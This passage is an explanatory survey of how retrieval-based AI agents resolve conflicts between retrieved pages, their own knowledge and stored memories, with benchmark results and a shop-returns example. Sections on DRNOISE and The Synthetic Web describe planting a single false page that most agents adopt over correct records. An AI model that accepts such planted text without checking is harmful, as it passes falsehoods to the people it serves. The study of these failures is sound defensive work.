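This argument also applies to AdaCAD, even though it adjusts its weight for each question. The divergence it uses is symmetric, so swapping the probabilities with and without the page leaves it unchanged. In both of the shop's cases, where the page with 14 days is either the new policy or a draft that the manager rejected, the model leans towards 30 days without the page and towards 14 with it. AdaCAD therefore computes the same weight in both cases.

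When a page contradicts the model, the page's reliability alone is not enough to settle which is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the page is right and the model wrong are the odds before looking at this particular case, multiplied by how much better the evidence fits the page being right than the model being right. Those starting odds depend on how reliable both the page and the model are. Suppose pages are right 90% of the time and the model 60% of the time, independently of each other. Only the page is right in 36% of cases, and only the model in 6%, so when exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the page by six to one. If the model were also right 90% of the time, the odds would be even.

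A measurement changes these odds only if it tends to differ between the two situations. Pham Van and Tran prove that if the divergence doesn't, no rule that uses it can beat the best rule that ignores it. But symmetry doesn't guarantee that the divergence will tend to be the same in both situations. For instance, wrong pages might produce larger divergences than right ones, and then a large divergence would be a reason to distrust the page. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

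### The GRACE experiments

Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE that keeps each question fixed and changes only the text supplied with it. The questions have answers in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the model receives a set of related facts with each one. Each set comes in four versions. One is correct, one lacks the fact that leads to the answer, one gets that fact wrong, and one includes both the right and wrong facts. The researchers also ask each question without any facts to see whether the model can answer it unaided.

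They ran thirteen methods on 675 questions in all four versions, using Qwen and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Four methods ran only on Llama. No method did well on both right and wrong facts. With Qwen, the methods that follow the text scored between 67 and 71 on right facts and between −61 and −74 on wrong ones. GenRead scored close to zero on both. Relying on memory didn't solve the problem, since Qwen by itself was right 43% of the time and wrong 45%.

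Many of the wrong facts are absurd. In one, Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*, and in another, the parcel company UPS owns Barbie. For 101 of the 675 questions, the wrong answer is "George Washington", which the software inserted by default. A model with good general knowledge has a fair chance of noticing such errors, but much less chance of noticing an outdated returns period, which is just as plausible as the current one.

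The researchers also found that AdaCAD's weight with Llama averaged 0.34 on wrong facts and 0.28 on right ones, so it responds somewhat to wrong facts. But among the wrong facts, the weight was almost the same whether Llama knew the right answer (0.345) or not (0.343). This supports the claim that the divergence detects a conflict between the text and the model without showing which is right, although the comparison covers only wrong facts. A more direct test would compare conflicts where only the text is right with conflicts where only the model is right.

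Llama could answer 267 of the questions correctly without help. When it received wrong facts for these questions, the results were as follows.

| Llama's response | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| Declined to answer | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

When the retrieved fact was wrong, all three methods lost most of the answers the model had known. The plain reader usually declined to answer, while AdaCAD usually repeated the wrong fact. When the retrieved fact was right, AdaCAD scored highest of any method with Llama, at 66.8 compared with 55.7 for the plain reader.

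Pham Van and Tran conclude that amplifying the text turns refusals into wrong answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CAD amplified the text more than AdaCAD and gave fewer wrong answers. CAD's weight was 1, while AdaCAD's can never exceed 0.69. The prompts also differed. The plain reader's prompt included an instruction to decline if neither source supported an answer, while CAD and AdaCAD used AdaCAD's own prompts. That instruction may explain some of the gap between 19.9% and 69.7%.

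### A system with an adjustable prior

The two researchers then built a system that uses both the model's knowledge and an estimate of π. It works in four steps:

1. Before answering, the model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true.
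3. The model reads the facts and the notes, each with a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe" to match its estimate. It then reports separately what the text says and what it knows.
4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and gives the best one if that probability is above 1/2.

The system was asked which award John Steinbeck received and was given a false statement naming the Alabama Hall of Fame. It reported that claim and added that, as far as it knew, he received the Nobel Prize in Literature.

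The operator's estimate of π comes in at the last step. The selector learned from data in which one version in four had only right facts, so it starts from a π of 0.25. For any other value, it multiplies the odds of every answer that comes from the text by

[π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75].

Suppose the selector gives the page's answer a probability of 0.4, or odds of two to three. At the starting value of π, the agent would decline. If the operator sets π to 0.75, the factor is 9 and the odds become six to one. The answer's probability rises to 0.86, so the agent gives it.

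Across all four versions of the GRACE questions, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The notes contributed most, and removing them lowered the Qwen score by 21.7 points. Merely allowing a model to use its own knowledge made very little difference. When the facts were wrong, the plain reader correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions that Qwen could answer unaided. With the notes, this rose to 67.0%.

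Pham Van and Tran also mixed right and wrong facts in different proportions and told the system the actual proportions each time. The table shows the scores with Qwen, calculated from their reported figures. The last column shows what the system would have scored if it had not been told the proportions and had stayed at 25%.

| Share of right text | Plain reader | Best existing method | System, true share | System, always 25% |
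|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | −1 | 24 | 23 |
| 25% | −30 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 3 | 16 | 37 | 41 |
| 75% | 37 | 39 | 51 | 53 |
| 90% | 57 | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| 99% | 69 | 70 | 72 | 64 |

The system in the last column is a fixed rule, so its scores lie on a straight line. It still beats the best existing method when up to 90% of the retrieved text is right. At 50% and 75%, it also outscores the version given the true share, both here and with Llama. Supplying the true share helps mainly at the extremes, adding 8 points when 99% of the text is right. Most of the gain on GRACE therefore comes from drawing out the model's own knowledge, and much less from the prior, even though the paper's argument is mainly about the prior.

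The starting value may be part of the problem. In another quarter of the GRACE data, the right and wrong facts appear together, and the text often leads to the right answer there too. So the true starting share was higher than 0.25, and the formula corrects too strongly towards the text.

### Where the gains disappear

The researchers developed the system on GRACE, and they say its scores there are an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere. Its advantage shrinks as the text gets more reliable, and at a share of 99%, its lead over the best existing method is within the margin of error. The system is also slow. It makes about a dozen model calls per question and takes 5.2 seconds with Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

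The original study of ClashEval, a 2024 collection of questions paired with documents, found that models were more likely to follow a document when they had less confidence in their own answer. An outside test of the system, with predictions recorded in advance, used 10,942 ClashEval records, and 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, well above the plain reader's −53.9 but level with Astute RAG. With Llama, it scored −29.1 and lost to GenRead, which scored −9.5 by ignoring the document and declining to answer 62% of the time. All these scores are negative, so an agent that never answered would have scored higher.

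ClashEval differs from the other collections in more than π. Its documents are ordinary prose, and its false answers include slightly altered numbers and dates. The selector for Llama gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Telling the selector the true share of right documents hardly helped, because its estimates were already wrong for this kind of text.

The system did not help where the model knew little. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time without retrieved text. The system scored 2.0 at its usual setting, while the plain reader scored 11.4. An earlier version of the selector also failed on another outside test, where it often picked something that a note mentioned only in passing, such as the Mississippi River when the question asked for an author.

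### Estimating the share of right text

A business has to estimate what share of its retrieved text is correct, whereas the researchers set that share themselves in the GRACE mixtures. Pham Van and Tran leave automatic estimation to future work and suggest rough values of 0.25 for unverified text, 0.5 for mostly reliable text and 0.9 or more for a carefully maintained collection.

Checking a sample by hand would be better. If an employee checks 100 answers taken from the shop's documents and finds that 90 are right, the true share is probably between about 83% and 94%. That is precise enough for a system whose score changes slowly with π. But when the manager changes the returns policy, the text about returns may go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong until the next refresh, while the text about delivery stays as accurate as before. A sample from last month or an average over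 the whole collection would miss this.

The formula allows a different π for each kind of source, though, so an operator could set separate values for the shop's own policy pages, suppliers' websites and forum comments. For the pizza question, even a rough distinction between a cookery site and an old Reddit thread might have been enough.

### Training a model to choose

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a training method that needs no estimate of π. The model first answers each training question without the retrieved text, then with it. A stronger model criticises the second answer, and the two models debate for up to five rounds, with a third model deciding when to stop. Training then makes the model more likely to give the correct answers that came up in the debate and less likely to give the wrong ones. The debate takes place only during training,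 so the finished model answers as quickly as before.

Huang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions, each with both correct and incorrect text. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were exactly right, from the lowest set to the highest.

| Method | Right text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 25–32% | 26–32% |
| Ordinary RAG | 66–74% | 8–13% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, an earlier training method | 75–81% | 29–44% |
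| TRACE | 87–91% | 37–48% |

TRACE improved on ordinary RAG with both kinds of text. This is consistent with the argument about fixed rules, since one fixed rule can outperform another on both kinds, but it shows that a fixed rule can be much better than the usual one. The results with a Llama model were similar, except that Knowledgeable-R1 did better on one of the sets with wrong text. When the text was wrong, both methods still missed at least half of the answers, except that Knowledgeable-R1 got 55% right on that same Llama set, where TRACE got 50%.

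When given wrong text, the trained model answered more questions correctly than the untrained model did with no text, so it can't simply have been falling back on what the original model knew. In some questions, only one step of the evidence was false, and the rest may have helped. Training may also have taught the model how this benchmark constructs its false passages, which wouldn't help elsewhere. Some of the improvement came from finishing answers rather than choosing the better source. Trained models sometimes stopped in the middle of an answer, writing "First" for "First Lady of the United States", so the researchers added a penalty for stopping early. Removing the penalty lowered the average from 65.5% to 61.4%, a larger drop than removing the debates caused.

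Huang and colleagues left out training questions for which neither source had the right answer, so TRACE isn't trained to decline to answer. It was also weaker when useful passages were mixed with irrelevant ones, which is what a real search usually returns. On one such set, the Llama version of TRACE got 31% right and Knowledgeable-R1 got 37%.

Results for trained methods can also change a lot when someone else runs the test. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TCR, which measures whether the text is on the right subject, whether it agrees on the facts, and whether the model could answer unaided, and gives the model these three signals. Ye and colleagues report that TCR cut the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's answer by 29.3 percentage points. On GRACE, it scored −41.5 on wrong facts, compared with −19.1 for the plain reader. Pham Van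 and Tran had to train their own copy, with partly different data and three repairs to the published code, so it may be worse than the original. TCR may also work mainly on the kind of conflict it was trained for.

### When the model's knowledge is the older source

Methods that protect a model's knowledge help most with facts that rarely change, such as who wrote a book or what glue is used for, but they can do harm with facts that do change. On GRACE questions about organisations, such as who runs or owns a company, Pham Van and Tran's system with Qwen scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader when the retrieved facts were right. Sometimes the model's memory was out of date, and the system used it instead of the newer text.

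They therefore recommend a π of at least 0.9 for prices, laws, internal policies and an agent's stored memories, which covers nearly everything the shop's agent deals with. The model never learned this shop's returns period in training, for example. But a high π also removes the protection that the model's own knowledge provides against bad text. At 0.99, the system scored −63.7 on wrong facts with Qwen, almost the same as the plain reader. If the agent finds only the old returns policy, it will repeat it.

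## When sources contradict each other

Suppose the search returns two pages from the shop's own collection, one giving customers 30 days to return shoes and the other 14. The pages would look the same in each of the following cases, but the agent should respond differently. If the manager changed the policy, the agent should give the newer figure. If 14 days applies only to sale shoes, the agent should ask which pair the customer means. If someone mistyped a number, the agent needs to find out which one is right.

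### Six kinds of contradiction

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort contradictions between texts into six kinds. The examples below come from their work on the ContextConflict dataset.

| Kind | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | One finding says that the diabetes drug metformin helps reverse lung scarring in mice, and two invented findings suggest otherwise | Gives the correct finding |
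| Inferential | Statements about a Czech choral conductor point to different conclusions about whether he loved music | Works through the reasoning, and says so if the matter is uncertain |
| Temporal | One text places a researcher at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, and another, dated 2038, says he has spent 14 years at Macquarie University | Works out which text applies to the date in the question |
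| Granularity | One diagnosis names a syndrome and another names the specific infection behind it | Explains how the two fit together |
| Perspective | Studies and surveys support different views on whether the school day should be longer | Presents the different views |
| Ambiguity | Peter Cusack is an English musician in one text and an Australian rugby league player in another | Covers both people, or asks which one the user means |

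For ambiguous questions, the study rewards answers that cover everyone with the name, whereas Liu and Roth recommend asking the user what they mean. Asking is safer when the agent is about to act. The agent can describe two Peter Cusacks in one answer, but if a customer with two orders wants a refund for "the shoes", it shouldn't refund both.

The dataset has 5,781 samples drawn from ten earlier collections. About 70% keep their original evidence. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates, and people checked some or all of the results, depending on how likely the changes were to alter the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Only the first three kinds of conflict in the table have a single right answer. The best scores were 68.0% on temporal conflicts, 61.5% on misinformation and 44.3% on inferential conflicts. Llama 3.1 8B,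 the smallest model, scored between 19.5% and 27.5%.

Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test. In the metformin example, the true finding and the two invented ones are written in the same style and cite no sources, so a reader who doesn't already know the research has little basis for telling them apart. In the conductor example, the last statement says that a scholar may study religious chant for historical reasons rather than from a love of music. That doesn't contradict the idea that he loved music, yet the answer key lists "uncertain", which the instructions allow only when the evidence leads to conflicting conclusions.

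The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Llama 8B's internal activations, and it could usually tell whether the evidence contained a conflict. They conclude that models often detect conflicts but fail to resolve them. However, the researchers made the conflict-free versions mostly by removing evidence, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise shorter prompts.

### The order of the evidence

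Where a good answer should draw on all the evidence, Yang and colleagues measured how much each text contributed. They worked out each text's share by using a small language model to calculate how likely the answer was with different combinations of texts. With Llama 8B, the first text accounted for 69% of the answer on ambiguous questions, which had about three texts on average, so an even share would be about a third. The first text's share was 38% for granularity and 35% for perspective, compared with an even share of around 20%. All seven models drew more on earlier evidence.

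"Evidence 1" still had the largest share after the researchers shuffled the texts, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that label then refers to the text now in first place or the one originally there. Only the former would show that position matters. Better support comes from an experiment in which the researchers shifted the model's activations towards the average of its activations for each text alone. Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved by less than a point on the same questions, though it gained 10 points on inferential ones. Only operators who can alter the model's internal activations can use this method.

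Not every model has this tendency, since the best order in Ouyang and colleagues' tests differed between models. The task may matter too, because those models had to pick one answer, whereas a summary can naturally start with the first text and give it more room. An operator can check whether page order affects an answer by asking the same question with the pages rearranged and seeing if the answer changes.

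### Newest, most common or most trusted

The simplest rule is to believe the newest source. This works when the newer text replaces the older one, but a new page can also repeat old information. If the manager cuts the returns period in June and a shoe blog posts the old 30-day period in July, the blog is newer but wrong. The rule also doesn't suit questions about the past.

Another option is to count sources and believe the majority, but this assumes that they reached their claims independently. Suppose the returns period is either 30 or 14 days, both are equally likely at the outset, and each page is right 80% of the time. Five pages say 30 and one says 14. If all six are independent, each page multiplies the odds of its own figure by 0.8/0.2, or four, so the odds in favour of 30 days are 4⁵ to 4, or 256 to 1.

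Now suppose that the five pages copied one report without checking it. They are right or wrong together, so they count as one source and multiply the odds of 30 days by four only once. The page with 14 days multiplies the odds of its own figure by four, so the odds are even. If that page is the shop's own and is right 95% of the time, it instead multiplies the odds of 14 days by 19. The odds are then 19 to 4 in favour of 14 days, a probability of 83%, although five of the six pages give 30.

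Repetition can change which source a language model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position. Most of the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

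To avoid counting copies as independent evidence, an agent needs to know where each page got its information. Links and citations help, as do identical wording and shared mistakes, since independent writers rarely make the same typo. A page that repeats a report after checking it is stronger evidence than a plain copy, but weaker than a separate investigation.

The models in this experiment in effect used a third rule, a fixed ranking of sources. A ranking is useful if it reflects who is likely to know the answer, but that depends on the question. For example, the manufacturer is a better source than the shop on a shoe's materials, but not on the shop's returns policy. Even within the shop, the official page should normally outrank a staff email, except when the manager has announced a change by email and nobody has updated the page yet.

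The models' own rankings of sources also rely on weak clues. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Asking a model which source it prefers isn't a dependable check, because in 38 of 195 comparisons its stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between claims. Most of the models still chose a side when they could answer "Can't be answered", even though nothing in the prompt indicated which claim was right.

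### When one page states the answer outright

An agent that searches the web can in principle do better than any of these rules, because it can look for more evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents do this when a false page offers a shortcut. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No page names the supplier, but the agent can work it out from certificate and delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. *DRNOISE* then adds a trade-publication review that names a different supplier, and changes nothing else.

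| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Solved tasks where the agent switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The agents that gave the false answer tended to search less and read fewer of the records. Some had already retrieved records that contradicted the false page but still gave its answer. General instructions to verify claims helped but did not solve the problem. The software around the model also affected how much accuracy dropped. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66 with a different research system.

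The test deliberately favors the false answer, which can be found on one page, while finding the true one takes many. On the real web, another page would often state the true answer. But a company's internal records can easily resemble the test, with a wrong summary of correct data.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a similar collapse in six leading models after the researchers placed one convincing false article at the top of the search results. The models did little extra searching, although they had unrestricted access to accurate pages. Agents also did badly on *MERRIN* (2026), a test that uses noisy and conflicting web pages. They averaged 22.3%, and the best setup reached 40.1%. But the test also requires agents to find and interpret images, video and audio, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the contradictions.

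### Contradictions with no single right answer

More searching could in principle have settled most of the disagreements described so far, but sometimes the missing information isn't in any source. A customer may have her shoes delivered to her office on weekdays and to her home at weekends. If she asks the agent to use her "usual address" and gives no delivery day, both stored addresses are correct, and the agent can't tell from them which one she means.

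Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, built a test called TANGLE from 541 such cases (this is a different Yang). The stored memories conflict for one of three reasons:

- A preference depends on the situation, and the question doesn't mention the situation. There are 193 of these cases.
- A habit keeps changing. For example, someone adopts a strict sleep routine, lets it slip and starts again. There are 121.
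- Sources disagree and it is unclear which has authority, as when a written insurance policy says one thing and someone has verbally allowed an exception. There are 227.

The researchers tried a simple rule on each group: the most common value for preferences, the newest for habits and a fixed ranking for sources. All three rules always pick a single answer, which is wrong in these cases. The test cases guarantee this result, so it doesn't show how often the rules fail in ordinary use. The vote for the most common value was tied in 28.0% of the preference cases, and in 71.5% the margin was at most one memory, so adding or removing one memory could easily change the outcome.

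A detector that looked for opposing words in the memories found about 98 of the 541 conflicts, a recall of 0.181. Such a detector would probably miss the conflict between "deliver to the office" and "deliver to the house", which contain no opposing words.

Five language models did better at noticing the conflicts than at acting on them. Two other models graded the answers on five skills worth up to four points each, and the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20. All five were weakest at asking a question that would resolve the conflict. In cases about changing habits, they recounted the history accurately (about 3.5 out of 4) but scored around 1 or less for matching their confidence to the evidence. They tended to recommend a fixed routine to someone whose history showed that routines didn't last. Language models produced most of the cases and grades, although two people who scored a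 sample were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time.

The agent often doesn't see the whole conflict because the memory system has already lost part of it. If the system saves the customer's office address but drops her home address, the agent has no reason to ask which one to use. When four memory systems extracted facts from conversations, Letta kept the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

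As a remedy, Yang, Xu and colleagues have the model decide what to do before it writes an answer. It can answer firmly, give a conditional answer, ask the user, check with a source, wait, or suggest something easy to reverse. They tell it to choose the least cautious option that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would be more serious. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o improved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little overall.

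### Keeping both claims until something settles them

An agent that can't yet resolve a contradiction may be able to do so later if it keeps both claims. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a memory system that normally keeps one current value for each fact. When a new report disagrees and nothing shows which is right, the system marks the current value as contested and stores the new one as an alternative. If later evidence settles the question, the system can make one value current and mark the other as contradicted.

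They tested this on 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object. Eight unrelated events followed, and then a check established where the object was. The system recorded both claims every time and warned about the conflict whenever someone asked before the check. After the check, it gave the right location in 137 of the 140 cases (97.9%).

A raw store, which keeps every report and leaves the model to sort them out when it answers, scored 57.1% after the later check. It had detected the disagreement in 96.4% of cases before the check, so the difficulty lay in using the check to resolve it. A store that always treats the latest report as true gave one confident answer before the check and was right only by chance. Graphiti, an existing memory system that uses dates to decide between facts, kept both reports as valid in only 10.7% of cases and scored 39.3% after the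 check.

The raw store might do better with a stronger model reading it, since the one in these tests had only about 4 billion parameters. The test is also much tidier than real use, where the system must recognise that two differently worded reports concern the same fact. Qin and Lu's more natural data contained hardly any open conflicts, so it didn't test this part of the system.

An agent still has to help customers while its sources disagree, but sometimes it doesn't need to know which source is right. If one policy allows shoe returns for 14 days and another for 30, the agent can accept a return on day 10 because both policies allow it. On day 20 only the 30-day policy does, so the agent should check with the order system or a person.

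Contradictions are also common when several agents share a memory, because each may have read different sources. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that reads a company's current approval policy while another relies on an outdated note. The system stores the two findings separately and labels each item as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A rule-based check looks for mechanical problems, such as two plans that need the same resource at once, and a language model handles the contradictions that the rules can't settle.

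A version for software projects scores each claim by the strength of its evidence. Changes to the code score highest, followed by settings and observations of the running program, and notes known to be outdated score lowest. A new claim replaces the current one if its score is higher, and if the scores are equal, the newer claim is used. A weaker claim is marked as contested, so the next agent can see the disagreement and the evidence behind it. The ranking is still fixed and can favor the wrong claim, but the rejected claim stays in memory.

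When several agents report the same value, the system combines their reports into one entry that lists all the sources. This keeps five copies of a report from looking like five separate findings, but an agent that counts the listed sources would still treat the copies as separate.

On 75 questions from ConflictBank with neutral source names, LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent reading all the evidence, 61% for a majority vote and 60% for a model acting as judge. It isn't obvious why the lead is so large. In a test on 50 questions, accuracy fell from 96% to 84% without the automatic check and to 82% without the language model's part. Both results are still far above those of the other methods, so neither part alone explains most of the gain. Zhou and colleagues used only one language model, Qwen3-Max, for this comparison.

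On invented software project notes full of outdated information, the system scored 83%, compared with 70% for the best running summary. But on histories built from real code changes, it scored 51%, compared with 61% for a summary written in one pass. The researchers suggest that the system's fixed categories missed details that the summary kept.

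## Replacing a fact that has changed

In January, a customer tells a shop's agent "I live in Boston". In February, she tells it "I moved to Austin". Both statements were true when she made them, so the agent doesn't have to decide which one is right, but it does have to record the change. How it does this affects where the next parcel goes and whether anyone can later work out why an earlier one went to Boston.

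### Changing the model's weights

A developer can change a fact in the model itself through model editing, which adjusts some of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about that fact, without training it all over again. The change often doesn't carry over to facts that follow from it. If a developer edits a model to name Matt Garman as the head of Amazon Web Services, the model may still give Andy Jassy's university when someone asks where the head of Amazon's cloud business studied. MQuAKE, a 2023 test of model editing, consists of such multi-step questions, and the editing methods of that time did far worse on them than on the edited facts themselves.

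Making many edits is also risky because the weights that change also help store other facts. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) groups weight edits with overwriting and deletion as changes that permanently lose information, so the losses build up with each change. A developer can restore a saved copy of the original weights, but this undoes every edit made since.

A customer's address belongs in the agent's memory rather than the model's weights, because one model usually serves all of the shop's customers. The agent can change an address in its memory without affecting anyone else.

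### Overwriting, adding or dating

A memory system can overwrite Boston with Austin, keep both statements, or keep both and record when each was true.

The memory system introduced in *Mem0* (2025) originally overwrote facts. One language model call extracted facts from the conversation, and another compared them with what was already in memory. For each fact, the model chose one of four operations: add, update, delete or no operation (*EvoMemBench*, 2026). The message about Austin would probably lead to an update. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), a later system with similar operations, an update replaces a record's text and the list of numbers used to search for it, and keeps only its ID. The agent then has the right address but can't tell where the customer lived in January unless the new text mentions Boston.

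Mem0, the company behind the system, has since abandoned this approach. It says overwriting sometimes erased key information and deletion sometimes removed facts that would matter later. In April 2026, Mem0 released a version that only adds facts, and an outside code review, also titled *Mem0*, confirmed in May that the open-source version works this way. The company reports that its LongMemEval score, which it measured itself on its hosted platform, rose from 67.8 to 94.4. It changed other parts of the system at the same time, so the gain may have little to do with the end of overwriting.

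A-MEM stores memories as notes and links related ones. It would link the Austin note to the Boston one, but the link shows only that they are related, so the model reading them has to work out which is current. Dates help, but the date on a memory, like a document's publication date, doesn't show how long the fact stayed true, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out about a similar design.

Zep stores facts as a graph, in which the customer and the two cities are points and "lives in" is a line, or edge, from her to a city. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that Graphiti, the software underlying Zep, keeps two timelines for each edge. One shows when the fact was true, and the other shows when it was recorded as current. When a fact changes, Graphiti marks the old edge as ended but keeps it in the graph.

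Suppose the customer moved from Boston to Austin on February 1 but didn't mention it until February 20. Ideally, the Boston edge then shows that she lived there until February 1 and that the agent's records listed her there until February 20. If someone later asks about February 10, the agent can answer that she lived in Austin but its records still listed Boston, which is why a parcel went there.

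This works only if the system knows when she moved, and "I moved to Austin" gives no date. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), an old fact stops being valid when the system takes in the new one, so the record would wrongly place her in Boston until February 20. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) lets the program using the store supply the date, but this is typically the date of the conversation, which leads to the same mistake. Asking the customer doesn't fully solve the problem. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "two months ago" about something that happened three months ago. For this reason, its system uses dates to rank memories and doesn't exclude those outside the stated period.

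If each system works as designed, the customer's later questions should get these answers:

| System | In memory after the move | "Where do I live?" | "Where did I live in January?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0, after an update | Austin | Austin | No answer, unless the new text mentions Boston |
| Current Mem0 | Both facts | Austin, if the model picks the newer fact | Boston, if the search finds it |
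| A-MEM | Two linked notes | Austin, if the model picks the newer note | Boston, if the search finds it |
| Zep | Boston (closed) and Austin (open) | Austin | Boston |

Actual results can be much worse. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested Mem0 on 102 invented cases. Mem0 answered correctly in 94% of cases about a past fact, 59% of cases where a fact had changed once, and 24% of cases where a fact had changed and then changed back. There were only 17 cases of each kind, and Vinayaka doesn't say whether that version of Mem0 still overwrote facts.

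A system can also keep old values but take them out of ordinary use. TOKI, a 2026 design listed in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), moves overridden facts to an audit record.

### What a small memory loses

LongMemEval tests how well chat assistants remember long histories. Of its 500 questions, 78 involve a fact that the user mentions in one conversation and changes in a later one, and most of these ask for the current value. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) compared two ways of answering these questions. In one, the model had the full text of the relevant conversations, about two per question. In the other, it read one conversation at a time, rewrote its notes after each, and answered from the notes alone. The notes could be at most 300 characters, or about 50 words.

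| Model | Full conversations | 300-character notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

With GPT-5.4, 13 questions went from right to wrong and one went the other way, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. Patel, who works at a company called Vrin, calls this a failure to keep facts current, but the examples look more like ordinary forgetting. When asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried, the agent answered that the user hadn't mentioned any. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel. Neither answer gives an outdated value. The study also doesn't compare changed facts with facts that never changed, so it can't show that changed facts are especially hard to keep.

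A larger memory didn't help in a follow-up test on 25 questions. Patel added unrelated conversations, so that each question came with about 48 of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the memory limit to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, because the agent got four more questions right but four others wrong. A test this small could easily miss a modest benefit. The agent also rewrote its notes about 48 times instead of twice, and it could lose information each time, even with more room.

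Patel then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 invented conversations and rewarded it for answering with the current value. Its average reward on these rose from 0.66 to 0.97. On the LongMemEval questions, its accuracy rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 right answers to 13. Six more right answers from a single training run is weak evidence for Patel's claim that training "closes the gap", and the model still got five out of six questions wrong. GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.7% under the same marking without this training.

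Commercial assistants have the same problem. Patel cites an OpenAI evaluation in which ChatGPT's memory correctly updated outdated information 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI hasn't released the test.

### Changes, mistakes and exceptions

An agent should replace an old statement only if the new one really supersedes it. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, distinguish three kinds of conflict between memories:

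- In a dynamic conflict, the fact has changed, as when the customer moves. The later statement is right.
- In a static conflict, a later statement wrongly contradicts something that can't change, such as a birthplace. The earlier statement is right.
- In a conditional conflict, both statements are right in different circumstances. For example, someone may drink coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

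They simulated conversations with 12 users spanning four years, averaging 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens per user. They also mixed in similar facts about other people in the users' lives. There were about 124 questions per user, with 91 on dynamic conflicts and about 17 on each of the other kinds. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of six memory systems answered correctly.

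| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 36 | 26 | 71 |
| LangMem | 50 | 19 | 16 |
| Letta | 40 | 22 | 84 |
| MemOS | 38 | 44 | 84 |
| Mem0 | 12 | 19 | 77 |
| Memobase | 41 | 42 | 24 |

LangMem did best when facts changed and worst when both statements were right, perhaps because it merges memories and loses the circumstances in which each applies. Mem0 had the opposite problem. MemOS had the best average, but one of the study's authors works at MemTensor, which develops it.

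Some errors occurred during the search for memories, and others occurred after it. For dynamic conflicts, LangMem's top three results included the right memory 78% of the time, but it answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Mem0 found the right memory only 20% of the time.

The static questions may be unfair to the systems. A birthplace can't change, but a user who names a second one may be correcting an earlier mistake. Unless something else in the conversation shows which statement is wrong, the agent should ask, but asking earns no credit under the answer key. However, even the best system recognised the contradiction in only 25% of cases.

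### Choosing by rule or by judgement

If both the old and new values are in memory, the system needs a way to choose between them. A fixed rule, such as always using the fact with the latest date, requires almost no computation and gives the same result every time. A language model can take the wording into account, but it is slower and less predictable.

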